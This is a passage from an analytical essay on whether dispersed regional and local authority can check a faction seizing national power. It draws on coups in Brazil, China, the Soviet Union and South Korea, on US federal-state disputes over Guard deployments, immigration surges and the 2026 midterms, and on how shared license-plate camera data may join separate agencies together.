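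The plotters mostly needed the regional army commanders to join them or do nothing. General Amaury Kruel, who commanded the army in São Paulo and was a friend of President Goulart, asked him to break with his left-wing allies. Goulart refused, and Kruel joined the coup. Goulart flew to Brasília and then to the far south. The head of the Senate declared the presidency vacant while Goulart was still in the country, and Goulart left for Uruguay within days. Miguel Arraes, the governor of Pernambuco, refused to resign, so soldiers arrested him.

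Brazil makes an unusually good comparison because a similar attempt had failed less than three years earlier. In August 1961 President Jânio Quadros resigned, and the three military ministers tried to stop Goulart, then the vice-president, from succeeding him. Leonel Brizola, the governor of Rio Grande do Sul, called out the state's police and broadcast appeals for resistance. The army commander in the south joined him. The ministers backed down, and Goulart took office with reduced powers.

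By 1964 Rio Grande do Sul had a different governor, who supported the coup. Brizola was still urging people to resist when Goulart arrived there, but he no longer commanded the state's police. The state's formal powers had hardly changed, so the difference lay in who held them and which side the army favoured. Many conservative Brazilians, including several governors, had come to see Goulart as a threat to the country. Under the American federal system, a faction in Washington that had the sympathy of half the governors would likewise have allies with their own police forces.

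### China: four arrests in one evening

The closest thing to a precedent for a change of control at the top of the Chinese system is the arrest of Jiang Qing and three allies, later known as the Gang of Four, in October 1976. Jiang was the widow of Mao Zedong, who had died on 9 September. The four held seats on the Politburo and had great influence over the party's propaganda. Hua Guofeng, the premier and Mao's chosen successor, opposed them along with Marshal Ye Jianying, the defence minister, and Wang Dongxing, who ran the party's General Office and commanded the leaders' guards.

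On the evening of 6 October they invited the three men to a meeting in the leadership compound, where guards arrested them. Other guards arrested Jiang at her home, and a team went to take charge of the national radio station. Very few people had to comply at that stage. Wang's guards had to carry out the arrests, and the troops around Beijing had to not interfere, which Ye's standing in the army made likely.

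Shanghai was the one place that might have held out. The Gang had risen to power there, and its followers controlled a large workers' militia, which they began to mobilise when they heard the news. But national leaders summoned the city's senior officials to Beijing, where they gave in, and sent new officials to replace them. Resistance faded within about a week, so a handful of people were able to decide who would run a country of more than 900 million.

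Provincial leaders and army commanders accepted Hua's orders because he was already the party's designated leader. A police minister who had arrested the Gang of Four on his own initiative could not have counted on their obedience. The case therefore supports the Communist Party's claim that the system is hard for factions from below to capture, but it also shows that a group already at the top faces few obstacles.

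Mao's death also mattered. Singh told Democracy Paradox that the risk of a coup rises when everyone knows a ruler's health is failing, because people start manoeuvring over what comes next. He was discussing Vladimir Putin and cited Robert Mugabe and Hosni Mubarak as examples, but the weeks after Mao's death fit the pattern. The General Office still shares control of the leaders' guards, and Xi Jinping's purges have left fewer senior commanders who could join such a group or object to it.

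### The Soviet Union: every top post, and still a failure

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 suggests that control of the centre is not enough. It failed even though the plotters held nearly every important post in the chain of command. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. The commander of the air force urged the defence minister to withdraw his troops, so The Strategy Bridge slightly overstates the plotters' support when it describes all the high-level officers as backing them.

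The coup's leaders didn't arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected in June as president of Russia, the largest of the Soviet Union's fifteen republics. Yeltsin went to the Russian parliament building in Moscow, climbed onto a tank to denounce the coup, and issued decrees claiming authority over Soviet forces on Russian soil. Soldiers then had two sets of orders to choose from. In Leningrad, the elected mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, persuaded the regional commander to keep his troops out of the city.

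By Singh's account, which Orbach summarises, the plotters had far more force than Yeltsin but lost the contest to shape expectations. Yeltsin's side spread the story, much of it untrue, that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were abandoning them in large numbers. The plotters came to believe that their troops wouldn't obey and called off the attack on the parliament building at the last moment, and the coup ended on its third day.

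Some of the soldiers' reluctance had nothing to do with Yeltsin. Troops had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and many officers felt that politicians had left the army to take the blame. They might have hesitated to storm any building full of people. Even so, a commander who hesitated in 1991 could say that he was obeying an elected president, whereas General Xu had no rival authority to cite when he refused to march on Beijing in 1989.

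Yeltsin's office was only weeks old. The Soviet Union had always been a federation on paper, but the Communist Party chose the republics' leaders. Competitive elections quickly made one of those republics a real power base. China has no elected provincial leaders, so a commander there who doubted his orders would have to look for support inside the party.

### South Korea: refusal at the centre itself

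Regional governments played almost no part in the failure of President Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law. South Korea has a national police force and a single army, and its provinces command no comparable forces. Yoon declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and soldiers and police went to the Assembly building.

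South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's members ask him to. The outcome therefore depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could get into the chamber and vote. Some climbed over the fence while staff piled furniture against the doors. At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about three and a half hours later.

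Commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag the members out, and they had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order, but the Constitutional Court found that he had given it and removed him from office in April 2025. The court credited the citizens who had gathered outside and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

On paper, South Korea's President Yoon needed only one chain of command to comply, and he lawfully headed it. His failure suggests that a unified force can split at the first demand for violence if its members live in a democracy and another national institution has the legal authority to contradict the president. Defenders of dispersed policing can't credit his failure to local government. In the United States, the equivalent national institution is Congress, whose members are much more likely than governors to be at the Capitol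 during an attempted seizure of power.

### What makes a state government an obstacle

The Prussian ministers opposed Papen, but he could replace them. Magalhães Pinto was safe in his office and used it to help the coup. Brizola in 1961 and Yeltsin in 1991 both opposed the plotters and still had some command, and in both cases senior officers came over to their side. A regional government seems to matter when its leader opposes the faction and the faction cannot quickly remove him.

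American governors are in a position more like Brizola's than the Prussians', since no president can dismiss them and some always oppose him. Neither Brizola nor Yeltsin could have beaten the national army, but they gave hesitant soldiers a reason to think the outcome was still open, which is all that Singh's theory requires. Governors would probably contribute most by doing the same early, since one who waited a week to see how things turned out would lose most of that influence.

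Chinese provincial leaders lack that security, so the contest there would be among a few people at the top. It could be over in an evening, as in 1976. If those people disagreed in public, commanders used to a single source of orders would have two, and they could not work out from the organisation chart which to follow.

### Holding a country is harder than taking its capital

A new ruler has to collect taxes, pay salaries and keep order in places his soldiers have never visited. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that this part is comparatively easy, because once everyone believes the armed forces support the new regime, people and institutions have strong reason to cooperate, and only details such as who reports to whom remain to be settled.

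Control of the national centre seems to be enough in a small centralised state, and perhaps in China. But that control depends on a chain of command that reaches the local police, because soldiers alone could not hold either China or the United States. James Quinlivan looked at past occupations and counterinsurgencies and found that the hard cases needed about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. At that rate, the United States would need nearly 7 million, about three times its active-duty forces and police officers combined. China would need 28 million, about six times its army, armed police and civilian police combined.

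No faction could recruit that many people, so it would need most of the public to acquiesce and most existing officers to keep working. In China, the new leaders could replace uncooperative police chiefs through the party, much as Hua's group replaced officials in Shanghai. In the United States, what Davidson calls "details" would include fifty state governments, some run by people who expected to lose everything if the faction won.

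Turkey has about a quarter of the population of the United States and a much more centralised state, yet it might have been too large for the 2016 coup plotters to control. DW judged that even if they had captured the government, they would have struggled to control the country without risking a long and bloody conflict, because Turkey's business elite and upper classes strongly opposed them. It added that coups are more likely to succeed in smaller and less advanced societies.

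Control of Washington would still give the faction the federal payment systems, the regular armed forces and the nuclear weapons. States depend heavily on federal money, and after a month without it many governors might decide to tolerate the new government.

Alternatively, they may refuse to give in, and the army may divide. In Spain in 1936 the plotters failed in Madrid and Barcelona but held much of the rest of the country, and the war lasted almost three years. A federal system could make such a war more likely, because each side would start with its own territory, revenue and police. Officers and governors would know this, and some would submit to avoid war. Resisting a faction in the capital means accepting some risk of civil war, as Brizola did in 1961 and Severing refused to do in 1932.

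## Did American states and local officials hold out in 2025 and 2026?

When Papen took over Prussia in 1932, its ministers sued, but he already controlled their police by the time a court ruled partly in their favour. American governors also sued when President Trump sent soldiers into their cities in 2025. They won the cases that mattered most and kept control of their police, and none of them had to decide whether to resist the army. Over the following year, the administration sent thousands of immigration agents into Minneapolis and demanded voter lists and ballots from states preparing for the midterm elections. The president's party then lost both houses of Congress.

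These conflicts are the best recent evidence on whether America's dispersed authority holds up when a president pushes against it, though they weren't attempts to seize the national government. The administration claimed a legal basis for each step, and it gave way on several of the most important ones when courts rejected its claims. It said it was protecting federal officers from violence and elections from fraud. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* quotes one critic, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, describing an "authoritarian takeover" of his state's National Guard.

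### Soldiers in three cities

The first deployment followed protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025. Some protesters threw rocks at officers and damaged property. Trump took command of 4,000 members of California's Guard for 60 days, relying only on Section 12406, and sent about 700 Marines. Newsom sued, and Judge Charles Breyer ruled for him within days. But a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Breyer's order. The panel held that courts could review the president's decision but owed it a "great level of deference", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard*. The administration then extended the deployment several times.

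Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, had watched soldiers reach Los Angeles before California could get a ruling, so he set out to block them before they reached Portland. KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle against Trump's National Guard* (2026) describes a weekend in early October when his plan nearly failed. A federal judge, Karin Immergut, issued a temporary order on Saturday. The next morning, Trump said he would send California Guard members, who were still under his command, to Oregon instead. That evening, Immergut issued a second order covering every state's Guard.

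Another Ninth Circuit panel later suspended Immergut's first order, citing the Los Angeles decision as precedent. The panel also relied on Justice Department data that the department later admitted was false. Judges are supposed to defer to the president because he knows the facts better, so the false data weakens the argument for deference.

Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois Guard on the same October weekend, over Governor JB Pritzker's objections. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, supplied another 200 soldiers. A federal judge blocked the deployment in Chicago within days. An appeals court agreed that the facts didn't justify the deployment but let the president keep command of the Illinois troops. The Texans waited for weeks and went home in November, according to WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025).

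Madison predicted that an attack on one state's authority would alarm the others, and the Democratic attorneys general reacted much as he predicted. Several had prepared for such deployments before the 2024 election. When the first one came, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told his staff to share everything they learned with the other states. Illinois's attorney general told KIOS that they now had each other "on speed dial".

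But Madison expected state militias to side with their governors, whereas these soldiers reported for federal duty when the president called them. They had little choice, because a federalized unit must obey the president unless his order is unlawful, and in June 2025 the courts were still deciding whether this order was. The governors could stop the deployments only by persuading judges to block them.

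### The argument that won

On 23 December 2025, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 against letting the Chicago deployment go ahead (Just Security).

Section 12406 lets the president federalize the Guard when he is unable "with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The administration argued that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, such as ICE's, and that protests had overwhelmed them. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court majority concluded that the phrase probably means the regular military. On that reading, the president can be "unable" to execute the law with the military only where the military could lawfully do so, and the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids it. To federalize the Guard under this section, he therefore needs separate legal authority to use regular troops for law enforcement, and those troops must be unable to do the job.

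The administration relied on a power that presidents have long claimed under the Constitution to use soldiers to protect federal staff and property. But it had always maintained that guarding a building doesn't count as executing the laws, so that the Posse Comitatus Act wouldn't restrict this power. The majority reasoned that, on the administration's own position, trouble in guarding a federal building is no reason to federalize the Guard under this section.

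The Court described these as likely conclusions at a preliminary stage, and it didn't decide how far judges may question a president's account of the facts.

Illinois had not made this argument in the lower courts, where both sides agreed that "regular forces" meant civilian officers. The trial judge disagreed, but Illinois declined to defend her interpretation on appeal, as Justice Samuel Alito complained in his dissent. The argument re-entered the case after Marty Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, filed a brief supporting it and the Supreme Court asked both sides to respond. The attorneys general credit their own preparation for the outcome. That preparation probably did win the early orders that kept soldiers in their barracks, but the argument that ended the deployments owed more to Lederman, who held no state office.

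The administration gave up quickly after that. Breyer had ruled earlier in December that the extended deployment in Los Angeles had to end. Bloomberg Law's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom's Control* (2025) reported that on 31 December the administration agreed to let that ruling stand while it appealed, which returned the troops to Newsom. Trump announced the same day that he was withdrawing the Guard from all three states, more than six months after Newsom had lost control of his troops.

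The same three Ninth Circuit judges returned to the Los Angeles case on 23 October 2026. The administration had tried to drop its appeal, but the majority refused to let it. According to *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, the judges worried that parties could otherwise escape unfavourable precedents by abandoning their appeals at the last moment.

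Judge Jennifer Sung, a Biden appointee, and Judge Eric Miller, a Trump appointee, then ruled that the deployment had exceeded the president's authority. They applied the Supreme Court's test and also rejected his claim that Los Angeles had been in rebellion. They wrote that a rebellion is a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole, and that describing the protests as a rebellion fell outside the "range of honest judgment". The third judge, Mark Bennett, also a Trump appointee, dissented because he thought the court should have let the administration withdraw.

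Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, notes that the decision had little immediate effect because the soldiers had left months earlier. He considers it important because it confirms that judges can review orders federalizing the Guard and need to give the president only limited deference. The decision binds later Ninth Circuit panels, but it concerns a preliminary order, and other appeals courts needn't follow it.

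### What the rulings left open

A president who wants soldiers in Chicago still has other ways to send them. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in *Trump v. Illinois* but not all the reasoning, wrote that the decision didn't affect the Insurrection Act or the president's claimed power to protect federal property with regular troops. He warned that the ruling might lead presidents to use the army more and the Guard less.

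That would weaken a governor's position. California could argue that Trump had taken its Guard away from it, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this as a violation of the state's rights. No governor has a similar claim over an army brigade. A state could still sue over what the soldiers did once they arrived, but a ruling would come after they had acted. Judge Breyer made such a ruling in September 2025, when he found that the troops in Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act.

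Kavanaugh also described a hypothetical in which limiting the president could be dangerous. A mob gathers outside the federal courthouse in Philadelphia and threatens to attack the judges. The police are outnumbered and regular troops are too far away. Under the majority's reading, he wrote, the president presumably couldn't use Section 12406 to call up the Guard. This limit may matter little in practice, because a willing governor could send the Guard and the president could invoke the Insurrection Act. It would matter most if the governor sympathised with the mob.

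The rulings also don't stop a governor from inviting troops in. Tennessee's governor, Bill Lee, welcomed the Guard to Memphis in October 2025. A state judge blocked its use there in November, but her order went on hold when the state appealed.

The courts kept unwanted soldiers out of Chicago but allowed them for over a year in Washington, D.C., where the president did not need a governor's consent. More than 2,000 soldiers had been on the capital's streets since August 2025, when Trump declared a "crime emergency", and in November a federal judge ordered an end to the deployment. Days later, a gunman shot two Guard members near the White House, killing one, and Trump sent hundreds more. An appeals court let the soldiers stay, and they were still there in October 2026, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump's California National Guard deployment unlawful*, which relays a report in The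 Hill.

### Minneapolis

The lawsuits over the Guard did not help Minneapolis in early 2026, because the president sent federal agents instead of soldiers. Immigration officers can enforce federal immigration law in any city without the mayor's consent. The administration began Operation Metro Surge in December 2025 and said it was pursuing dangerous offenders and fraud in Minnesota's welfare programmes. By mid-January, about 3,000 agents were in and around the city, which had about 600 police officers.

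State and local officers outnumber federal ones by about six to one nationwide, but here federal agents outnumbered the city police by five to one. A president can concentrate his officers in one city, whose mayor can't borrow the police of fifty others. But the president can't do this everywhere at once. The administration had pulled many of its officers out of Chicago in November to start operations in New Orleans and Minneapolis.

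The city could keep its own police out of immigration enforcement, and residents could follow and film the agents. Nobody in Minnesota could order the agents to leave or stop them from making arrests. The agents shot and killed two American citizens, Renée Good on 7 January and Alex Pretti on 24 January. Federal officials said the agents had acted in self-defence, but many people who saw the videos disputed this. The FBI shut state investigators out of the inquiry into Good's death. After Pretti's death, federal agents turned state investigators away from the scene even though a judge had given the investigators a warrant.

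Governor Tim Walz called out his National Guard only to support local police, and it never confronted federal agents. On 15 January Trump threatened to invoke the Insurrection Act, and the Pentagon told about 1,500 soldiers in Alaska to get ready, but he did not invoke it.

Minnesota and its two largest cities asked a federal court to end the operation. They argued that Washington was using the agents to force them to abandon policies they had a constitutional right to keep. Their best evidence was a letter that Attorney General Pam Bondi sent Walz on the day of Pretti's death. It urged him to give Washington the state's voter lists and welfare records and to repeal the state's sanctuary policies. On 31 January Judge Katherine Menendez refused to stop the operation. She found no precedent for using the ban on commandeering against federal officers who were enforcing federal law themselves.

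Political pressure seems to have changed the administration's mind. Tens of thousands of people marched in severe cold, several Republican senators called for an investigation into Pretti's death, and Senate Democrats refused to fund the Department of Homeland Security without new limits on its agents. Trump sent his border adviser, Tom Homan, to take charge. Homan withdrew 700 agents on 4 February and announced the end of the surge on 12 February. He said it had succeeded, and he credited county jails that had agreed to hand over more prisoners. His explanation is hard to assess, but if he was right, the independence of local sheriffs also helped the administration, because each sheriff could make his own arrangement with it.

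The administration complied with the Supreme Court on the National Guard, but during the operation ICE violated many trial judges' orders in less prominent cases. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 court orders that the agency had violated in 74 cases since the start of January. Most concerned people in immigration detention.

### Voter lists, ballots and the midterms

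The administration could put agents on the streets of Minneapolis without local help, but it couldn't change how states ran the midterms unless state officials cooperated or courts forced them to. Trump had urged Republicans to "nationalize" voting in at least 15 places. The White House said it was protecting election security, above all from voting by non-citizens, which studies have repeatedly found to be extremely rare.

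President Trump began with executive orders. In the first, issued in March 2025, he tried to require people registering with the federal voter form to provide documents proving citizenship, but federal judges blocked this. In the second, he tried to restrict mail voting through changes at the Postal Service. The Supreme Court rejected that attempt less than two months before the election, according to the Associated Press.

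The Justice Department also wanted the states' voter registration lists, which it said it needed to find non-citizens. The Korea Times' *How Trump could interfere in US midterm elections* reported that the department sued 30 states and the District of Columbia to get them, and had lost more than two dozen of the cases by the election. Several other states, mostly Republican-led, handed over their lists voluntarily.

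Utah was a Republican exception. Lieutenant Governor Deidre Henderson, who runs the state's elections, refused to hand over voters' private information because she believed that state and federal law prohibited it. The department sued her, investigated her and threatened her with criminal prosecution. A federal judge ruled in her favour, and in late November she told FOX 13 News that she had heard nothing from the department since the election (*Utah's Board of Canvassers certifies the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026). Theories of party loyalty predict that officials like Henderson will give way to a president of their own party, so her refusal is stronger evidence for dispersion as a check than refusals by Democrats are.

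Local officials had no such choice in Fulton County, Georgia, which was central to Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election. In January 2026, FBI agents with a warrant approved by a federal magistrate seized about 700 boxes of ballots and other records from that election. The count had ended more than five years earlier, so the seizure couldn't change the result. Election officials worried that agents might do the same during a live count, when even a short interruption could break the record of who had handled each ballot and give a losing candidate grounds to reject the result.

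The most direct attempt to affect the 2026 count came in the last weeks before the election, when the Justice Department told California to set aside the ballots of about 20,000 people it suspected of being non-citizens. It made the same demand of Washington state for more than 400 people, and Washington refused. On 2 November, the day before the election, the Supreme Court declined to force California to comply.

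Lower courts had been blunter. In a ruling quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Justice Department's Interference Before Midterms Was Unsuccessful, Unprofessional and Unprecedented* (2026), one federal judge accused officials of "a campaign to intimidate, threaten and coerce state and local officials". John Jones, a former federal judge interviewed there, thought courts were also reluctant to disrupt an election once voting had started. That reluctance helped the states because the federal government was the side seeking a change. It might be less helpful to a state that needed a judge to act quickly.

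Election officials had prepared for immigration agents at polling places and federal officers seizing voting machines in the 2026 midterms, but neither happened. The Justice Department sent about 1,000 monitors around the country, its largest deployment ever, but said they would be unarmed and that none would come from the FBI or ICE. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) described a fairly normal election day. New Mexico received reports that monitors in the county around Albuquerque were questioning voters, and when state officials complained, the department promised to deal with it.

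A week before the vote, Trump said he would accept the results "if they are honest". On election night he said he was "absolutely willing" to accept them and blamed Republican candidates for the defeat, according to PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) reported that Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, their largest House majority from any election since 1990.

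### Certifying a defeat

County and state officials then had to certify the results, and a few of them could have disrupted the process. KJZZ's *Arizona's leaders certify midterm results. Counties don't claim fraud* (2026) reported that all 15 Arizona counties sent in their results without objection, though some had tried to avoid certifying in earlier elections. Michigan's state board has two Democrats and two Republicans, so two refusals could have deadlocked it. A former Republican state senator asked the board to audit voting machines first, but all four members voted to certify, according to CBS News' *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifiy midterm electon results* (2026).

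Utah's board of statewide elected officials also voted unanimously to certify the state's midterm results. Several Utah Republicans had asked Henderson to delay certification for an investigation of the voting equipment and ballot paper. She replied that the board's only duty was to determine the result of the vote. According to KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*, she said other Republican secretaries of state had received similar requests.

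Republican members of county boards in six Colorado counties refused to certify the midterm results. The refusals made no difference, because Colorado law requires only a majority of each board to sign, and the state certified the whole election on 27 November (Robinson 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). The Boulder member who refused said he wasn't claiming to have evidence of wrongdoing, but objected that the board was vouching for a system it had no power to examine.

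Local independence could easily be a weakness when election results are certified, because any of the thousands of local boards could hold up a result. States reduce this danger by limiting that independence. They give the boards very little discretion and let courts order them to certify.

The Justice Department filed one lawsuit aimed at certification itself. Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska, faced another candidate named Dan Sullivan, and the New York Times reported that Democrats had helped recruit the second man to confuse voters. On Trump's orders, the department sued to delay certification if the senator lost narrowly to the Democrat, Mary Peltola. KYUK's *Alaska certifies midterm election, starting the clock for challenges and recounts* (2026) reported that Peltola won by about 12,000 votes, more than two and a half times the second Sullivan's total, and that the department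 asked an appeals court to dismiss its case. The Republican governor said on television that he wasn't sure Peltola would take her seat, but Alaska law puts the lieutenant governor, also a Republican, in charge of elections, and the state certified the result on 23 November.

The longest certification delay reported in the news came from a lawsuit by the local Democratic Party in Clark County, Indiana. The party got a court order that held up certification after the election board voted not to count ballots from a polling place that had technical problems. The order lapsed, and the clerk certified the results in early December, about two weeks late, according to Indiana Public Media's *Clark County clerk certifies election results after delay caused by lawsuit* (2026).

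Two Republican House members, one in North Carolina and one in Tennessee, lost by roughly 300 votes each and conceded. By the beginning of December, only three House races were undecided. One was in Minnesota, where the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount, and the other two were in Louisiana, which had runoffs planned for 12 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

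### What stopped the administration

State and local officials held out best when the administration needed something from them, and worst when it could use its own people.

| Federal action | Could officials block it just by refusing? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Guard in Los Angeles | No | Soldiers stayed for months, until the courts turned against the president |
| Guard in Portland and Chicago | No | Courts blocked the deployments and the president withdrew |
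| Agents in Minneapolis | No | The administration ended the surge after public protest |
| Seizure of Fulton County's 2020 ballots | No | The FBI took them |
| Demands for voter lists | Yes, unless a court ordered otherwise | Courts mostly sided with the states |
| Demands to set aside ballots | Yes, unless a court ordered otherwise | Washington refused, and the Supreme Court wouldn't compel California |

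Dispersed authority made the most difference in the elections. If an interior ministry ran American elections, as in many countries, the president could have appointed someone who would hand over the lists and set aside the ballots. Voters' lawyers might still have sued, but only to reverse what the government had already done. In the actual dispute, the Justice Department had to ask the courts to compel the states, so inaction favoured the states.

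In the Guard cases, the courts mattered more than dispersion did. Dispersion helped by giving the courts a plaintiff with a large legal staff and a clear injury, but no governor could have ended the deployments alone. Judges didn't divide neatly by party. Miller, a Trump appointee on the Ninth Circuit, voted against the president, and so did a Supreme Court with a conservative majority. But the same Ninth Circuit judges had sided with Trump sixteen months earlier, so a governor who relies on the courts may have to wait for judges to change their minds.

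Protest seems to have had the most effect in Minneapolis, where the courts refused to intervene. Even there, protesters couldn't force 3,000 armed agents out of the city. Their influence came from making the operation politically damaging for a president whose party faced an election in nine months.

The administration's restraint is the hardest part to judge, because outsiders have no good way to tell what caused it. Trump could have invoked the Insurrection Act in January, kept soldiers in Chicago in defiance of the Supreme Court, or sent agents to seize ballots in November. He may have held back because he thought these steps were wrong, expected to lose in court, or doubted that officials would carry them out. In the last two cases, the courts and the states would deserve some of the credit for his restraint.

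The size of the Democratic victory also made restraint easier. Depriving Democrats of a House majority would have required overturning at least 42 of their wins, in races run by many different officials. A close presidential election is much more vulnerable. In 2020 Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined, and losing all three would have left him tied in the Electoral College. The Justice Department dropped its Alaska suit because the margin was too wide for the suit to matter, so we can't infer from that decision what it would have done if the margin had been 500 votes.

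### Why a lawful contest is weak evidence

A faction attempting an open seizure of power would differ most obviously from the Trump administration in how it treated the courts. The Supreme Court's ruling on Chicago worked because the president withdrew his troops after he lost. A faction that had already decided to break the law would be much less likely to withdraw, and because judges have no soldiers, someone else would have to enforce the ruling.

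Courts can also be too slow to stop a coup. California sued in June 2025 and regained control of its National Guard at the end of December, which is quick for a constitutional dispute. The Portland case shows that a judge can issue an emergency order within hours, but a faction could hold the main government buildings by then.

Very few people faced the choice at the center of Singh's theory. No colonel had to decide whether to fire on a crowd, and no police chief whether to block an army convoy. The officials who resisted mostly risked lawsuits and insults. Henderson risked prosecution, but she had reason to expect a fair hearing. Guard soldiers generally followed what looked like lawful orders from the president, against the wishes of their governors. This doesn't establish whether they would follow plainly unlawful ones.

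The peaceful outcome should change a reader's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that American dispersion would defeat an open seizure. If it would, the disputes of 2025 and 2026 might have had a 95% chance of ending as peacefully as they did. If it wouldn't, the chance might still have been 80%, since an administration that obeys the most important court orders would probably have backed down anyway. The peaceful outcome should then raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 54%. Someone who thinks the president was already close to defying the courts would choose a lower figure than 80% and learn more from the result.

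The rulings could still help a little in a real attempt, because they changed what soldiers know. If a future president orders a Guard colonel into Los Angeles under Section 12406, the colonel can find out that judges ruled against a very similar order. He can also expect other colonels to know it, which in Singh's account makes each of them less likely to go along. But the president's lawyers will have read the same rulings and would probably advise him to invoke the Insurrection Act instead. The colonel would then have no recent decision on whether that order was lawful.

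## Does AI join America's separate agencies together?

Deidre Henderson could keep Utah's voter list from the Justice Department because the department needed her to hand it over. If federal agencies could find the same information in a database that Utah already shares, she would still have the right to refuse, but her refusal would achieve much less. In this way, AI could weaken the check that America's separate agencies provide without anyone changing the law.

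America's separate agencies might become joined through shared data and suppliers, through agreements that put local officers under federal direction, or through automation that lets a small federal force manage without local help. Most of the evidence so far comes from immigration enforcement, which is ordinary federal work and not a seizure of power. But a faction that took over the federal government would inherit the connections this work has built.

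### One search, thousands of cameras

Flock Safety sells police departments cameras that photograph every passing car. Its software records each car's licence plate, make, colour and details such as a roof rack in a central database. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report from the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights (UWCHR), describes the sharing rules. Each department can keep its records to itself or share them with agencies it picks, statewide or nationwide. A detective with national access can type in a plate once and search records from the cameras of thousands of other agencies.

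Flock told Axios for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) that it has more than 120,000 cameras. Over 5,000 law enforcement agencies have contracts with the company, according to NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026). That is less than a third of American police agencies, but few suppliers reach so many. SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* reported that 82% of the 133,607 plate readers volunteers had mapped by August 2026 belonged to Flock.

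Flock denies having a contract with ICE, although researchers at the University of Michigan (2026) wrote in June that ICE had recently signed one. ICE can use Flock's cameras without a contract by asking a local officer to run the search. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* first documented this in 2025, using search logs from the police in Danville, Illinois. The logs covered June 2024 to May 2025, when officers around the country made more than 4,000 searches for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Reason pointed out that Illinois law prohibits using plate data for immigration enforcement.

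Some federal agencies searched local records directly. UWCHR found that the Border Patrol had searched the records of at least 17 agencies in Washington state in 2025, and that ten of them hadn't explicitly authorised it. UWCHR couldn't tell whether Flock had opened its network to the Border Patrol or the departments had ticked a box for national sharing without realising what it did. Flock admitted that it had "communicated poorly" about a trial programme with federal agencies. It later ended the trial, which it said was aimed at human trafficking and fentanyl, according to La Nación's *¿Las cámaras Flock Safety ponen en riesgo a los migrantes?*.

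An audit in Columbus, Ohio, found that outside agencies and local officers had searched the city's Flock camera records up to 15,577 times for possible immigration reasons, according to WOSU's *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (2026). That was fewer than one in a thousand of the 19.6 million searches the system had handled since November 2023. Federal agencies made just over 700 of the possible immigration searches, and police forces with 287(g) agreements with ICE made another 600, according to WOSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026). Most of the rest came from police forces without such agreements.

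The true number could be higher or lower. Some Homeland Security searches concern child abuse or trafficking, so the audit may have counted cases unrelated to deportation. It may also have missed some deportation cases, because auditors can only go by the reason an officer types in. In *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who has seen officers enter "hehehe" and "LOL".

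Having thousands of independent agencies makes a country harder to command, but it also makes a person easier to find once those agencies share their records. Someone looking for a car needs only one willing department with access to the right cameras, so a single department's refusal does much less to stop them than in the earlier model, where a faction needed every command to comply. If, hypothetically, 300 departments have access and each independently has a 1% chance of agreeing to run the search, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

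### Cities that closed the connection

The police chief of Dayton, Ohio, told residents that his department would not share data with any federal agency and said this promise was "written in the contract", according to Dayton Daily News' *Dayton adding 27 more license plate readers*. An internal investigation then found that a network-sharing setting had given other agencies more access than the city intended, which led to more than 7,000 immigration-related search requests, according to WHIO's *Community voices frustrations amid Flock camera data sharing investigation*. Dayton switched off its license plate cameras in May 2026, and Jalopnik's *Unsure With How To Cancel Service, City Officials Are Covering Flock Cameras* reported that workers covered them with black trash bags.

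Columbus kept its cameras but restricted searches and data sharing. It first blocked searches that gave immigration or reproductive care as a reason. It then stopped sharing with departments that had 287(g) agreements, and later left the national network and, in July 2026, the statewide one. The deputy police chief calculated that these limits, if in place from the start, would have cut the roughly 15,000 searches to about 300. Leaving the wider networks is probably the most reliable step, because it works even if officers lie about their reasons for searching.

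The Illinois secretary of state also ordered Flock to cut off federal access after his auditors concluded that the company had broken state law by letting Customs and Border Protection use Illinois data. Richmond, Virginia, blocked federal access too, according to Krishnamoorthi's office, which is helping to lead an inquiry into Flock by House Democrats.

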